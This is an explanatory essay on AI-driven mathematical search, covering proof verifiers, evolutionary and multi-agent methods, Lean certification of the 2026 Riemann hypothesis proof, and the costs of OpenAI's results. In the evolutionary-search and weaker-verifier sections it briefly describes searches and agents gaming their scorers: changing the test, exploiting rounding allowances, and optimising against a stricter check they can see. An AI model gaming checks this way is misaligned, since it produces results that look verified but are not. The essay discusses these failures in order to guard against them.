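If a verifier can check parts of a solution, the model doesn't have to get everything right in one attempt. Suppose a proof needs five lemmas (smaller results on the way to the main one), and the model proves each of them in one attempt out of ten. It will prove all five in the same attempt only once in 100,000 attempts on average. If a proof checker can confirm each lemma separately, the model needs an average of only ten attempts per lemma, or 50 in all.

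A search of this kind starts with a problem, a verifier and usually a plan for breaking the problem up. The model proposes a step, the verifier accepts it or returns an error, and the model repairs the step or tries another. The accepted steps together form the solution. *Numina-Lean-Agent* (2026) found that repair did significantly better than independent attempts under the same search settings. Most of the system's competition problems cost about $50 each, but two harder ones cost around $300 and $1,000.

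Breaking up a problem can also keep a single search productive for longer. *WybeCoder* (2026) describes a system that writes programs along with proofs that they work. When GPT-5 worked through the task in one sequence, starting a second copy became a better use of compute than continuing the first after about 22 calls to the model. A single copy remained the better use of compute up to about 1,200 calls when the system split the task into subgoals and shared progress among its agents.

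The arithmetic above takes the five lemmas as given, though finding the right ones may be the hardest part of the problem. *Putnam 2025 Problems in Rocq using Opus 4.6 and Rocq-MCP* (2026) shows what can happen when the right ideas aren't found. A coordinating model assigned agents to problems from a university mathematics competition and sent them proof strategies, and Rocq, a proof checker similar to Lean, tested the results. The system solved seven problems in 5.2 hours. On each of two others, it used more than 80 agents, many of which worked on the same central difficulty without a fundamentally new idea. Their attempts were highly correlated, so the last 70 agents contributed far less than the first ten.

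### Evolutionary search over programs

Some problems have answers that are better or worse rather than right or wrong, such as how tightly a set of shapes can be packed. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, is the best-known system for these. It starts with a description of the problem, a simple program that produces a poor answer, and an evaluator that scores any program. It then repeats a loop, which *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares to natural selection:

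1. The software selects some of the better programs found so far and puts them in a prompt.
2. A language model proposes changes, which produce new programs.
3. The evaluator runs each new program and scores it.
4. The software adds the best working programs to its database and starts again.

If the software kept only the highest-scoring program, the search would soon get stuck making small changes to one idea. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) mentions two remedies. Programs can evolve in separate populations, called islands, which occasionally exchange their best members. A method called MAP-Elites instead keeps the best program of each kind, such as the best short one and the best long one. At the end, the user has a high-scoring program but no proof that it is the best possible.

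*Progress over Points* (Jin, Hendryx and Nath, 2025) used an open version of this loop on a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible. The loop started from the best human-written program, which took 175.2 seconds, and produced about 900 variants over 90 rounds. The best variant took 172.7 seconds, a 1.4% improvement, in line with earlier human records. Asking the model to describe an idea in words before writing code produced many more broken programs, but also the best ones. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that another open system matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks, so the method doesn't depend on Google's models.

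The evaluator is the weak point, because the loop improves whatever the evaluator measures. Jin and colleagues had to keep the data and the error measure fixed so that programs could not improve their scores by changing the test. Setting up a good score also takes a long time. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts using AlphaEvolve who spent many months of effort finding hidden constraints and adjusting the score until the system produced valid solutions. Many famous conjectures have no useful score, because it is hard to measure how close a failed proof attempt came.

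### Agents that share results

Several agents can each be given the same problem and a way to communicate, such as a shared log. They exchange partial results and return the best solution that any of them reaches. Sharing could let one agent finish what another began. It could also avoid duplicated effort, since *Learning to Share* (2026) points out that agents working separately repeat a lot of each other's work.

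Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, compared teams of communicating agents with equal numbers of independent agents on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to discover. They ran 64 trials per game with single agents and 20 with each size of team, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6. Teams of five solved 8.0% of games, against 2.2% for the best of five independent agents. The teams used nearly twice as many tokens as the five independent agents, but matching their success rate would have taken 33 independent agents and 4.9 times the team's tokens. The result depends heavily on a few games, since teams of five solved only four of the 25 in any trial.

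Another test used a packing problem and gave 20 teams of three the same total working time as 60 single agents. The best team filled 94.5% of the available area on average, compared with 88.3% for the best single agent. The winning team's log shows how sharing helped. One agent proposed placing pieces where they touched the most neighbours, but its program was slow and barely improved the score. A second agent reimplemented the idea from the first agent's message and made it fast enough to work. A third extended it to count contact with the walls of the box.

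Other work has found that teams can do much worse than single agents. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested 260 combinations of models, tasks and ways of organising agents, giving single agents and teams the same total compute. Compared with a single agent, teams ranged from 80.8% better on financial analysis that divides easily into parts to 70% worse on planning tasks where each step depends on the last. Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent when that agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time. Their statistical model explains only about 37% of the variation in performance, so such thresholds are rough guides at best.

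The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Kim and colleagues divided a fixed budget among the agents, whereas Park and colleagues usually gave each agent a full one. When Park and colleagues split one agent's budget among five on two of the games, the team did worse than the single agent. Agents working alone also did better than teams until each agent had used about 400,000 output tokens. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks where agents can't reliably tell which partial solution is better, teams of two never overtook two independent agents.

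Communication between agents therefore seems to improve results for the same total budget if each agent has enough budget to make progress alone and can measure that progress. A run concentrated on one problem easily meets the first condition. The second is harder to meet in pure mathematics, although checked lemmas can provide a partial measure.

Besides using tokens, sharing results can introduce errors. *Learning to Share* stores only selected results in a common memory, but *Ask on Demand* (2026) warns that shared memory can lose useful details and spread misleading information. One safeguard is to review results before agents build on them. The mathematical system Danus, described in *Turing Agent* (2026), keeps a shared network of facts and has a separate language model check each entry. This is weaker than formal proof checking, and a false lemma that gets through could mislead every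 agent. Keeping agents in separate groups, as OpenAI did in September, limits that danger.

Keeping a long record of past work can also hold agents back. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (Tan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent, four separate agents and a team of four on four programming tasks, giving each setup the same token budget. As their records grew, the agents made smaller and smaller edits and stopped improving. On one contest problem, 30 more proposals from each member of a stalled team raised the best score by 1.4%. When the researchers erased everything except the best solution and restarted the team from it, the same number of proposals raised the score by 9.2%, at about 60% of the cost. Restarting also helped single agents and separate agents, but the researchers ran each version only three times and the gains varied widely.

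### When the verifier makes mistakes

More attempts help only if there is a way to identify a correct answer among them. In Brown and colleagues' 2024 experiments on MATH, 10,000 attempts almost always included a correct answer. But when the researchers chose an answer by majority vote or with a scoring model, accuracy rose only from 40.50% with 100 attempts to 41.41% with 10,000.

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024), Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan showed that false positives, meaning wrong answers that the verifier accepts, limit accuracy however many attempts a model makes. They had each model write at least 200 programs per task on one benchmark and 50 on another, then ran the programs that passed a standard set of tests through a much stricter set. Weaker models wrote more programs that passed the standard tests but failed the stricter ones. Some did this so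 often that even unlimited attempts could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o. If faulty programs do harm, further attempts can make the overall result worse, and the best number of attempts was often below ten.

Iyengar has since worked out an exact formula. Suppose the verifier accepts a correct answer with probability τ and a wrong one with probability f, and the user picks at random among the accepted answers. Write a = τp for the chance that an attempt is both correct and accepted, and s = a + f(1 − p) for the chance that it is accepted at all. After N attempts, the chance of ending up with a correct answer is:

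(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The second factor approaches 1 as N grows, so the chance of choosing a correct answer cannot exceed a/s, however many attempts are made. In the earlier case of 10,000 attempts with p at 1 in 10,000, a verifier that accepts every correct answer and one wrong answer in 1,000 would accept, on average, one correct answer and ten wrong ones. Coverage is still 63%, but the chance of choosing a correct answer is only about 9%, and a million attempts would not improve it. If the verifier accepts only one wrong answer in a million, the limit rises to 99%.

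Harder problems therefore need stricter verifiers as well as more attempts. If p falls to 1 in a million, the same one-in-a-million error rate lowers the ceiling to 50%. Adding more AI judges may not help, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers on one mathematics benchmark were accepted by at least six of eight language models acting as judges. A majority vote among judges lowered the ceiling on that benchmark, though not on a set of science questions. A vote helps only if it multiplies the acceptance rate for correct answers by a larger factor than the rate for wrong ones.

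## How a claimed solution is checked

A run with thousands of agents produces far more mathematics than people can read. If 10,000 agents each offered one candidate proof, an expert who spent a week on each would need almost 200 years to check them all. The verifier therefore has to use little enough computation to check every candidate. It also has to be very reliable, because on a hard problem even rare false positives can outnumber the correct answers.

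Lean meets both needs once someone has translated the proof into it, but until recently translation was the obstacle. In Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI*, Floris van Doorn of the University of Bonn says that one page of a textbook proof takes several days or even weeks to formalize, even when all the concepts are already in the computer. GPT-6 Astra produced the Lean version of OpenAI's 166-page Navier–Stokes manuscript in 17 hours. At three days a page, a person would take about 500 days, and probably longer, because research is usually harder to formalize than a textbook.

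Proofs are harder to formalize in some fields than in others. The de Bruijn factor is the ratio of a formal proof's length to the human proof's length. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) suggests that this factor may be very large in theoretical computer science, which would explain why so few of that field's theorems have been formalized in Lean.

### What Lean establishes

A Lean file contains definitions, a statement and a proof. The author can use any amount of automation to build the proof. Lean reduces the proof to elementary logical steps, and a small part of the program, the kernel, checks every one. If the kernel accepts the proof, the statement follows from the definitions and Lean's axioms, the few principles Lean assumes without proof. The check is the same whether a person or a language model found the argument, and however many failed attempts came before it.

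The kernel is software, and Lean has had bugs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that the usual safeguard is to check a proof with several versions of the kernel, which programmers have written in different languages. A bug in one version is unlikely to be in another, so a proof that passes several is much safer than a proof that passes one.

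### What people still have to check

Lean can't check whether the statement in the file matches the famous problem. The mistake may be in a definition rather than the statement. In May 2025, *MENTA v6* (González, 2025) announced a formal equivalence with the Riemann hypothesis, "verified without sorry". Five minutes later, another user quoted a comment in the code that labelled the zeta function, which the hypothesis is about, as a stub, or placeholder. Even if the deduction was valid, it therefore proved nothing about the real zeta function.

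Authors can also add assumptions by declaring new axioms in Lean, and a proof that assumes its own conclusion will pass. This can be done honestly, for example to rely on a published theorem that nobody has formalized. On November 29, 2026, the organisation Axiom Math announced an extension of the Riemann proof that declares three outside results as axioms. According to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, an independent check found exactly those three declared axioms, but someone still has to confirm that they match the theorems they stand for.

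Finally, the proof may be unfinished. Lean lets authors write "sorry" in place of a missing proof so that they can work on other parts first. A file containing "sorry" still compiles, with a warning. The American Institute of Mathematics uses it to publish open problems in Lean. Its entry for the irrationality of the Euler–Mascheroni constant, which nobody has proved, consists of the statement followed by "sorry".

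One Lean command lists every axiom on which a theorem depends, including any "sorry", so it reveals both added assumptions and missing steps. But comparing the formal statement with the original problem takes mathematical judgement, so a claim that the code compiles is by itself weak evidence of a solution. *Lean Formalization of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Logan, 2025) announced a full formalization that compiled with no "sorry", and the problem remained open.

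### What the Riemann hypothesis states

The zeta function starts as the sum ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, which mathematicians extend to complex numbers, those with a real and an imaginary part. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and in 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part ½. If he was right, the prime numbers are spread about as evenly as they could be, in the sense that the number of primes up to x stays within roughly √x of a known estimate.

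Mathlib, the main shared library of mathematics in Lean, already contained a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes it. In words, if ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is ½. The statement excludes 1 because the true function becomes infinite there, while functions in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one. The statement was written before anyone had a proof, so nobody could have shaped it to fit one. Loeffler and Stoll's project also proved a classical theorem about primes, which is some evidence that its definitions are correct.

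### How Alpöge and Claude found a proof

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced in a four-page note on his website that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) summarises his timeline. Serious work began on October 6, the day OpenAI announced a weaker result about the zeros that the hypothesis concerns. On October 20 he was still trying various approaches, including one through the distribution of primes. The breakthrough came on November 15, when he and Claude combined several methods. By his account, they had a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a family of related functions, by the next day. Alpöge waited until the day after Anthropic's stock market debut to publish.

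He started from a 1969 proof by Sergei Stepanov of a similar statement in a simpler setting, where functions take the place of whole numbers. Stepanov's argument relies on functions that vanish to a high order, meaning their derivatives vanish too. Whole numbers have no derivatives, which was the obstacle to using the same idea for the original hypothesis.

Alpöge says he had the pair combine two very different ideas that worked in a toy version of the problem, then guided them to a similar situation in the real one. This led them to consider replacing the missing derivatives with a chain of theta lifts, which are operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. In the passages quoted in TheZvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he credits Claude with suggesting a chain of √X lifts for a weighted count of primes up to X. A count up to a million would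 therefore need 1,000 lifts. He says there were tens of such contributions, and that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

By this account, a specialist chose the direction and Claude did most of the hardest work. But the account comes from one participant, who works for the company that makes Claude. According to Hindustan Times, he also warns in a footnote that his description of Claude's parts, which he took from a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense".

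Alpöge has disclosed neither his prompts nor his compute budget, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*, and International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* notes that the announcement didn't name the version of Claude. The length of the code gives only a minimum for the computation used. If a line averages 15 tokens, which is a guess, writing out the final 17 million lines once would take about 260 million output tokens, or one five-hundredth of what the Navier–Stokes run used. The failed attempts may have used vastly more. The proof therefore shows what a mathematician and a model could do in six weeks, but not what a given amount of computation can achieve.

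### Checking 17 million lines

Alpöge published no paper, only 17,374,215 lines of Lean code in 175,187 files. The code is about seven times the size of Mathlib, and only one file contained any comments, according to ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*. He explained in his note that a written version came to more than 250,000 pages of unreadable machine prose. Many outlets repeated the figure, but on November 23 he said he had been joking, as Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports. Defector was not sure whether to believe that either. The page count is best ignored as a measure of the proof, but anyone can check the line count.

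The checks began within hours. Eisenstadt and Metz report in *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis* that Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran the code on his own computer and saw at least three other successful checks by mathematicians on the first day. On November 21 the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in a joint statement that "both the statement and the proof" were correct. The Lean Focused Research Organization, the non-profit that develops Lean, endorsed it, as did the Mathlib Initiative.

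Lean files can contain programs that run during compilation, and a dishonest author could use one to interfere with the result. To avoid this, the checkers worked from an export, a plain record of the logical steps that contains nothing to execute. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) adds that two of the programs they used, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that the programs cannot accept an incorrect proof.

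Sutherland kept a public log of his own checks. All the files compiled, and the five main theorems, which include the Riemann hypothesis and generalized versions of it, depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, which ruled out hidden assumptions and any remaining "sorry" placeholders. Three independently written checkers, nanoda, con-leche and lean4lean, accepted the proof. Five files at first exceeded lean4lean's limit on the number of steps, but passed when he raised it. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that a separate rebuild, on a machine with no network connection, matched the 61.5-billion-byte exported proof byte for byte.

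The comparison with the original problem was unusually easy because Mathlib already contained a version of it. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that version, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The generalized result covers only Dirichlet L-functions, not every function for which mathematicians have made similar conjectures.

Checking also took far less time than the six weeks of searching. Compiling the original files took about 21 hours on a powerful rented machine. After that, nanoda checked the export in less than 28 minutes and con-leche in just over three. The remaining technical risk, as Understanding AI points out, is that all the checkers share an unnoticed bug, but this is far less likely than an error in a long proof that only people have read.

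### From 17 million lines to 76,000

Volunteers tried to shorten the proof by deleting code that the final theorems never used. They removed at most about 8%, and their version never compiled. On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released two much shorter versions, one of about 300,000 lines that is meant to be readable and a compact one of about 76,000, not counting comments and blank lines. The compact version is less than half a percent of the original length.

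Claude wrote all the code for both, with direction from people. Sernau said he had expanded every definition until the proof was one long argument, simplified it across the old file boundaries and then condensed it again. Some parts needed completely new arguments. The compact version builds in one or two hours on an ordinary computer that already has Mathlib. It proves the same five theorems, and Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo finished checking it on November 26 without finding an error.

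The shortening shows that the original length was a poor measure of the theorem's difficulty, since much of the code was left over from detours in the search. With a formal proof, an editor can make drastic changes and find out at once whether the argument still works.

As of early December 2026, nobody had documented a substantive error in the proof. The Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the problem as unsolved on November 22. The prize rules are the same as for Navier–Stokes.

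### Verified but not yet understood

James Maynard of Oxford told The New York Times that he was 98 or 99% certain the proof was correct, but that "we really wanted to know why it was true." Mathematicians had believed the hypothesis for decades and wanted a proof mainly for the ideas it would contain, and a certificate from Lean supplies none. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* describes proofs as a source of the highest certainty and of understanding.

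Some mathematicians think Alpöge should have waited. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof without fully understanding it. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* collects similar reactions, including that of Andrew Granville of the Université de Montréal, who considered the release "garbled" and wanted an intelligible account first. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said mathematics is about the question "why?", which the proof doesn't answer.

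Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago agrees that a proof can now exist without understanding, but he defended the release. He compared Alpöge to someone who finds the right volume in a library of every possible book and doesn't claim to have written it. "Now the work on RH can begin," he wrote, according to Hindustan Times.

A verified proof is useful even before anyone understands it. Many results in number theory and some in computing assume that the generalized Riemann hypothesis is true. James McKee of Royal Holloway told New Scientist that these results now become theorems outright, according to RMF24's *Czy AI pomogła rozwiązać jedną z największych zagadek matematyki?*. That applies only where the version Alpöge proved is enough, since some results assume the hypothesis for wider families of functions.

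The explanations have also come faster than the critics might have expected. Rubinstein has set out the basic argument in 15 steps. It connects the primes with theta functions and elliptic curves, and constructs objects that are divisible by very large numbers but cannot be very large. These properties conflict because a non-zero whole number can't be smaller than a number that divides it, and this eventually leads to the exponent ½.

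His longer account, which he wrote with help from three AI systems, had reached 265 pages by November 22 but still lacked readable proofs of several intermediate results. AI also did much of the work on two other expositions, which are 1,155 and 1,687 pages long. No one has independently reviewed either in full. Any of these accounts could depart from the Lean code, as OpenAI's Navier–Stokes manuscript does.

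The release seems to have encouraged people to look for an explanation, which weakens the case for waiting, although Alpöge left much of that work to others. An organisation deciding whether to pay for a run may want new ideas as well as a verified answer. If so, it should also budget for simplifying the result and writing it up afterwards.

### Weaker verifiers

Most research has no equivalent of Lean, and even in mathematics, expert review is the normal check. Experts can often reject a bad proof quickly. In 2018, the mathematician Michael Atiyah presented a five-page argument that he said proved the Riemann hypothesis. Within about a day, Daniel Litt called it "incorrect, or at best far from complete" in Gizmodo's *Mathematicians Skeptical of Supposed Million-Dollar Proof*. Accepting a long proof is much slower, because the reader must be satisfied with every step.

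A proof may also have no qualified reviewers, since some areas of mathematics have fewer than a dozen active researchers. In 2020 Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist, asked people who work on formalization to check one of his proofs because nobody else knew the subject well enough, and they confirmed it after half a year. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, mathematicians also learned of a 940-page draft by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who had worked on the Riemann hypothesis without AI. Masullo says the draft is far from ready, and ČT24's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy od AI je správný, věří matematik řešení „svatého grálu“* reports that experts are fairly sceptical of it. Although the draft is written for people to read, its correctness is much less certain than that of 17 million lines nobody has read. A concentrated run that produced hundreds of such drafts would soon produce more than the people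 able to judge them could review.

Numerical tests are easy to run, but they usually check only some of the cases. Before November, computers had confirmed that more than ten trillion zeros of the zeta function lie where Riemann conjectured, which was encouraging but proved nothing about the rest. In 1897 Franz Mertens made a related conjecture about the whole numbers up to x that have no repeated prime factor. He conjectured that the count of those with an even number of prime factors and the count of those with an odd number always differ by less than √x. This holds in every case anyone has calculated, but Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele proved in 1985 that it fails for some larger x.

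When the answer to a question is a single object, such as a counterexample to a conjecture or a factor of a large number, one calculation can check it, however the model found it. Organisations therefore have good reason to choose such questions for large runs, or at least to have some agents look for a counterexample.

Scoring programs are the easiest verifiers to satisfy without solving the problem. Suppose a program scores arrangements of circles in a square and ignores overlaps smaller than a millionth of a unit to allow for rounding errors. A long search will tend to find arrangements that use the whole allowance, and some will appear to beat the record only because their circles overlap. If a scorer tests an inequality at 1,000 points, a search may find a function that satisfies it at all of those points but violates it between them.

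More computation makes this problem worse, since a longer search has more chances to find a flaw in the scorer. One remedy is to use the fast scorer during the search and a stricter check on the few best results, such as exact arithmetic for the circles or a proof that covers every point for the inequality. Agents that can see the stricter check's results and try again will begin to optimise against it as well, so the people running the search should not give them access to it.

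## One large effort or many small ones

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run cost millions of dollars, and Levent Alpöge worked with Claude for six weeks to prove the Riemann hypothesis. But in October 2026, a month after the Navier–Stokes announcement, OpenAI published results on hundreds of open problems, most of which had taken one prompt and a few hours of computation each. Hard problems may therefore need very large budgets or a specialist's sustained attention, or better models may be enough.

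The table lists the main published cases from 2026. The dollar amounts are for tokens, mostly at public prices.

| Problem | Date | Computation or cost | Human steering | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Proof, ten research problems | February 20 | Not disclosed | Some expert feedback | OpenAI published attempts at all ten |
| Unit-distance conjecture | May 20 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Disproof |
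| Weaknesses in cryptography (Anthropic) | Late July | $100,000 | Prompts that asked for hard findings | Weaknesses found |
| OpenAI's ten results | August 1 | About $2,000, probably for all ten; failures not disclosed | People helped to write the manuscripts | Ten results with Lean proofs |
| Zeros of the zeta function (Anthropic) | August 10 | About 60 subagents for a day and a half | Not disclosed | New result |
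| FrontierMath Erdős, 68 problems | 2026 | Up to $300 or 72 hours each; over $220,000 for all attempts | Choice of problems and limits | Two solved within the limit, five in all |
| Navier–Stokes with a force | September 5 | 130 billion output tokens, or $6.5 million | Choice of problems, transfers of agents, new prompts | Lean-checked proof |
| Five problems with Meta's Muse Spark | About October 1 | Not disclosed; ordinary chat window | Mathematicians were co-authors | Six papers |
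| OpenAI's October release | October 6 | About three hours of ChatGPT Pro per result | Usually one prompt | 372 groups of results from about 4,000 problems |
| Zeta and Hodge results in the same release | October 6 | Not disclosed | Non-standard procedure; people edited the zeta paper | Lean-checked zeta result; Hodge proof |
| Riemann hypothesis | November 20 | Not disclosed | A specialist chose the direction | Lean-checked proof |
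| Navier–Stokes without a force | November 20 | Not disclosed | Two mathematicians worked with AI | Claimed proof, not fully open to checking |

### Successes without failures

In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than n, and more slowly than n^(1+ε) for any positive ε. OpenAI found a disproof in May while evaluating an unreleased model, according to its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) gives the date as May 20. The disproof shows that, for some fixed positive ε, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with more than n^(1+ε) such pairs. Mathematicians have since built on it, including in a paper that refutes another well-known conjecture, about sums and products of real numbers.

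The unit-distance result is significant, but it is weak evidence about the budget such a result needs. OpenAI's August post doesn't include the cost of the result or the number of other problems in the evaluation, so the model could have found the disproof cheaply at the first attempt or after a long and expensive search.

The ten results of August 1 cover a wide range of mathematics. One determines the maximum volume of a convex body whose centre of mass is its only interior point with whole-number coordinates. Another disproves a conjecture by Alain Connes about when an algebra built from a group determines that group. OpenAI says its system generated the mathematical arguments, and that people then used the same model to prepare the manuscripts.

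The price of roughly $2,000 probably covers all ten problems. It does not include failures, because it is based only on the tokens "needed to find solutions" and OpenAI calls the ten "a selection". It also seems to exclude the writing and formalization, which came later. According to noze, the Lean repository lists a working time of one week, but the week may include the formalization.

OpenAI had been more open in February, when it took part in First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems that their authors had already solved. *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) includes attempts at all ten, so readers could judge the failures as well as the successes. However, experts gave the models feedback during the week-long sprint, so the exercise did not test computation alone.

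### What failures do to the price

Epoch AI's benchmark FrontierMath Erdős is much more useful because it counts the failures. It allows up to $300 or 72 hours for each of its 68 open problems, and AI systems solved two within those limits. If every attempt had cost $300, the total would have been $20,400, or $10,200 per solution. Counting only the two successful attempts would give $300 per solution, which is too low by a factor of 34.

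All the attempts together cost more than $220,000 and solved five problems, which is two and a half times as many solutions for at least roughly 11 times as much money. If all 68 problems had been equally hard and the extra money had bought independent attempts, the earlier coverage formula for repeated attempts would predict about 19 solutions. The shortfall suggests that a few problems were slightly too hard to solve at $300 and most were much harder. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of budget, though, because the additional attempts may have used different models or settings.

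Anthropic's result on the zeros of the zeta function used more computation on a single target. About 60 subagents (agents started and directed by another agent) worked for a day and a half. If they all ran throughout, that was about 2,200 agent-hours, less than half as much as OpenAI later used to solve the Euler equations and under 1% of the estimate for the Navier–Stokes run. Willison notes that Anthropic had spent $100,000 on tokens a few weeks earlier in its search for cryptographic weaknesses, for which it prompted Claude to ignore the easy ones. These figures don't show whether a tenth as much computation would have been enough.

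### Four thousand problems in October

OpenAI said on September 21, in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, that the internal model behind the Navier–Stokes result had also resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. On October 6 it released 722 manuscripts in 372 families. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, a family can contain a main result along with its consequences or alternative proofs. There are therefore far fewer than 722 separate discoveries.

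Some of these problems were very well known. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) lists a proof that five colours are not enough to colour the plane so that points one unit apart always have different colours, and a method that is, in theory, faster for multiplying large grids of numbers. The time needed for n-by-n grids grows roughly as a power of n, and the new paper lowers the best known exponent from about 2.37 to 2.25. A third paper contains a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central conjecture about which problems are hard even to solve approximately. In a post that TheZvi quotes, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that his wife had worked towards a proof of the conjecture for as long as he had known her.

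According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a version of ChatGPT that spends longer on its answers. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) convert this to 1 to 20 million tokens, or $100 to $1,000, but stress that the conversion is very rough. The 10,000 Navier–Stokes agents wrote an average of about 13 million tokens each, so a typical October result may have taken no more tokens than one of those agents wrote.

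OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. The prompt was to produce a full solution even if the problem was open. Engadget reported that OpenAI had released no prompts, but Leech and colleagues found the prompts for ten of the results. Andrew Sutherland, who later checked the Riemann proof, would treat the single-agent claim as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the work.

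The 372 problems are 9% of the roughly 4,000 that OpenAI had given the model, but that isn't really a success rate. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI published only results it considered significant enough, so the model may have solved others. OpenAI also claims full solutions for only 63% of the 372, or about 234, and solutions of special cases for another 27%. Full solutions alone make up 6% of the 4,000, before allowing for errors. Leech and colleagues point out that OpenAI had earlier announced a rate of 45%, but the two rates may come from very different sets of problems.

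The failures must have taken up most of the computation. If an unsuccessful attempt used as much as an average successful one, all 4,000 attempts would have used between 4 and 80 billion tokens, fewer than the 130 billion OpenAI used on Navier–Stokes alone. They would have cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,100 to $11,000 per published family, rather than $100 to $1,000. Failed attempts may well have run longer than successful ones, which would raise the estimates for the sweep.

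### How many of the October results are reliable

The best figure for how many main results Lean had checked in the first few days after the release is about 156. Leech and colleagues found complete Lean certificates for 42% of the 372 main results, and Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* gives the same percentage. The 42% does not apply to all 722 manuscripts. Reports seem to conflict partly because they count different things. OpenAI's post says only "many", and Fortnow's list marks any family with a formalization, which may be a looser standard than a complete certificate. OpenAI also planned to add more, so later counts should be higher.

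The proportion varied between fields. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London read 30 of the manuscripts in number theory, his own subject, and found seven relevant and only one verified by Lean, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). As of October 10, Leech and colleagues knew of no one who had confirmed that the formal statements across the collection matched the original problems.

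OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on October 7, less than a day after the release. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces all three withdrawals to one sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had a Lean proof, according to TheZvi. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. Not all of these contained mathematical errors, since the changes included clearer assumptions and an updated citation as well as repaired proofs and corrected claims.

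Three withdrawals out of 722 is a low rate, but it reflects only one day of checking. Other errors could spread in the same way. For example, one paper claims that no algorithm can decide whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions, and its proof depends on two other new papers that nobody had confirmed. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thought OpenAI should have announced the Lean-checked manuscripts first.

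### The results that needed something more

OpenAI has named two results that did not follow its standard procedure. One is a proof of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium Prize problem, for a special family of geometric objects called CM abelian varieties. The other is that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Excluding zeros from a strip of constant width was a major advance towards the Riemann hypothesis, because mathematicians had previously excluded them only from a region that narrows with distance from the real axis.

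The zeta result is among the best supported in the release. It has a Lean proof whose nine-line statement uses the standard definition of the zeta function, and an outsider has repeated the check. People edited the 199-page paper to make it easier to read. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much computation the result took, but Leech and colleagues infer from the non-standard procedure that it took far more than three hours.

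The November results on the Riemann hypothesis and on Navier–Stokes without a force involved more human guidance, which may reduce how much a model has to search. In ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026), Meta says mathematicians solved five open problems with its Muse Spark model through an ordinary chat window. Without token counts for the November work or Meta's, nobody can say how much computation the experts' help replaced.

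### Better models or larger budgets

The October sweep is good evidence that better models matter a great deal. One new model, with little or no help on individual problems, produced hundreds of results at a typical cost close to Epoch's $300 limit. Specialists had worked on some of these problems for decades, so the list probably doesn't consist only of easy problems that nobody had tried. Published results also rose from one in May to ten in August and hundreds by October, apparently without a large increase in the cost of each, so larger budgets alone don't explain the rise.

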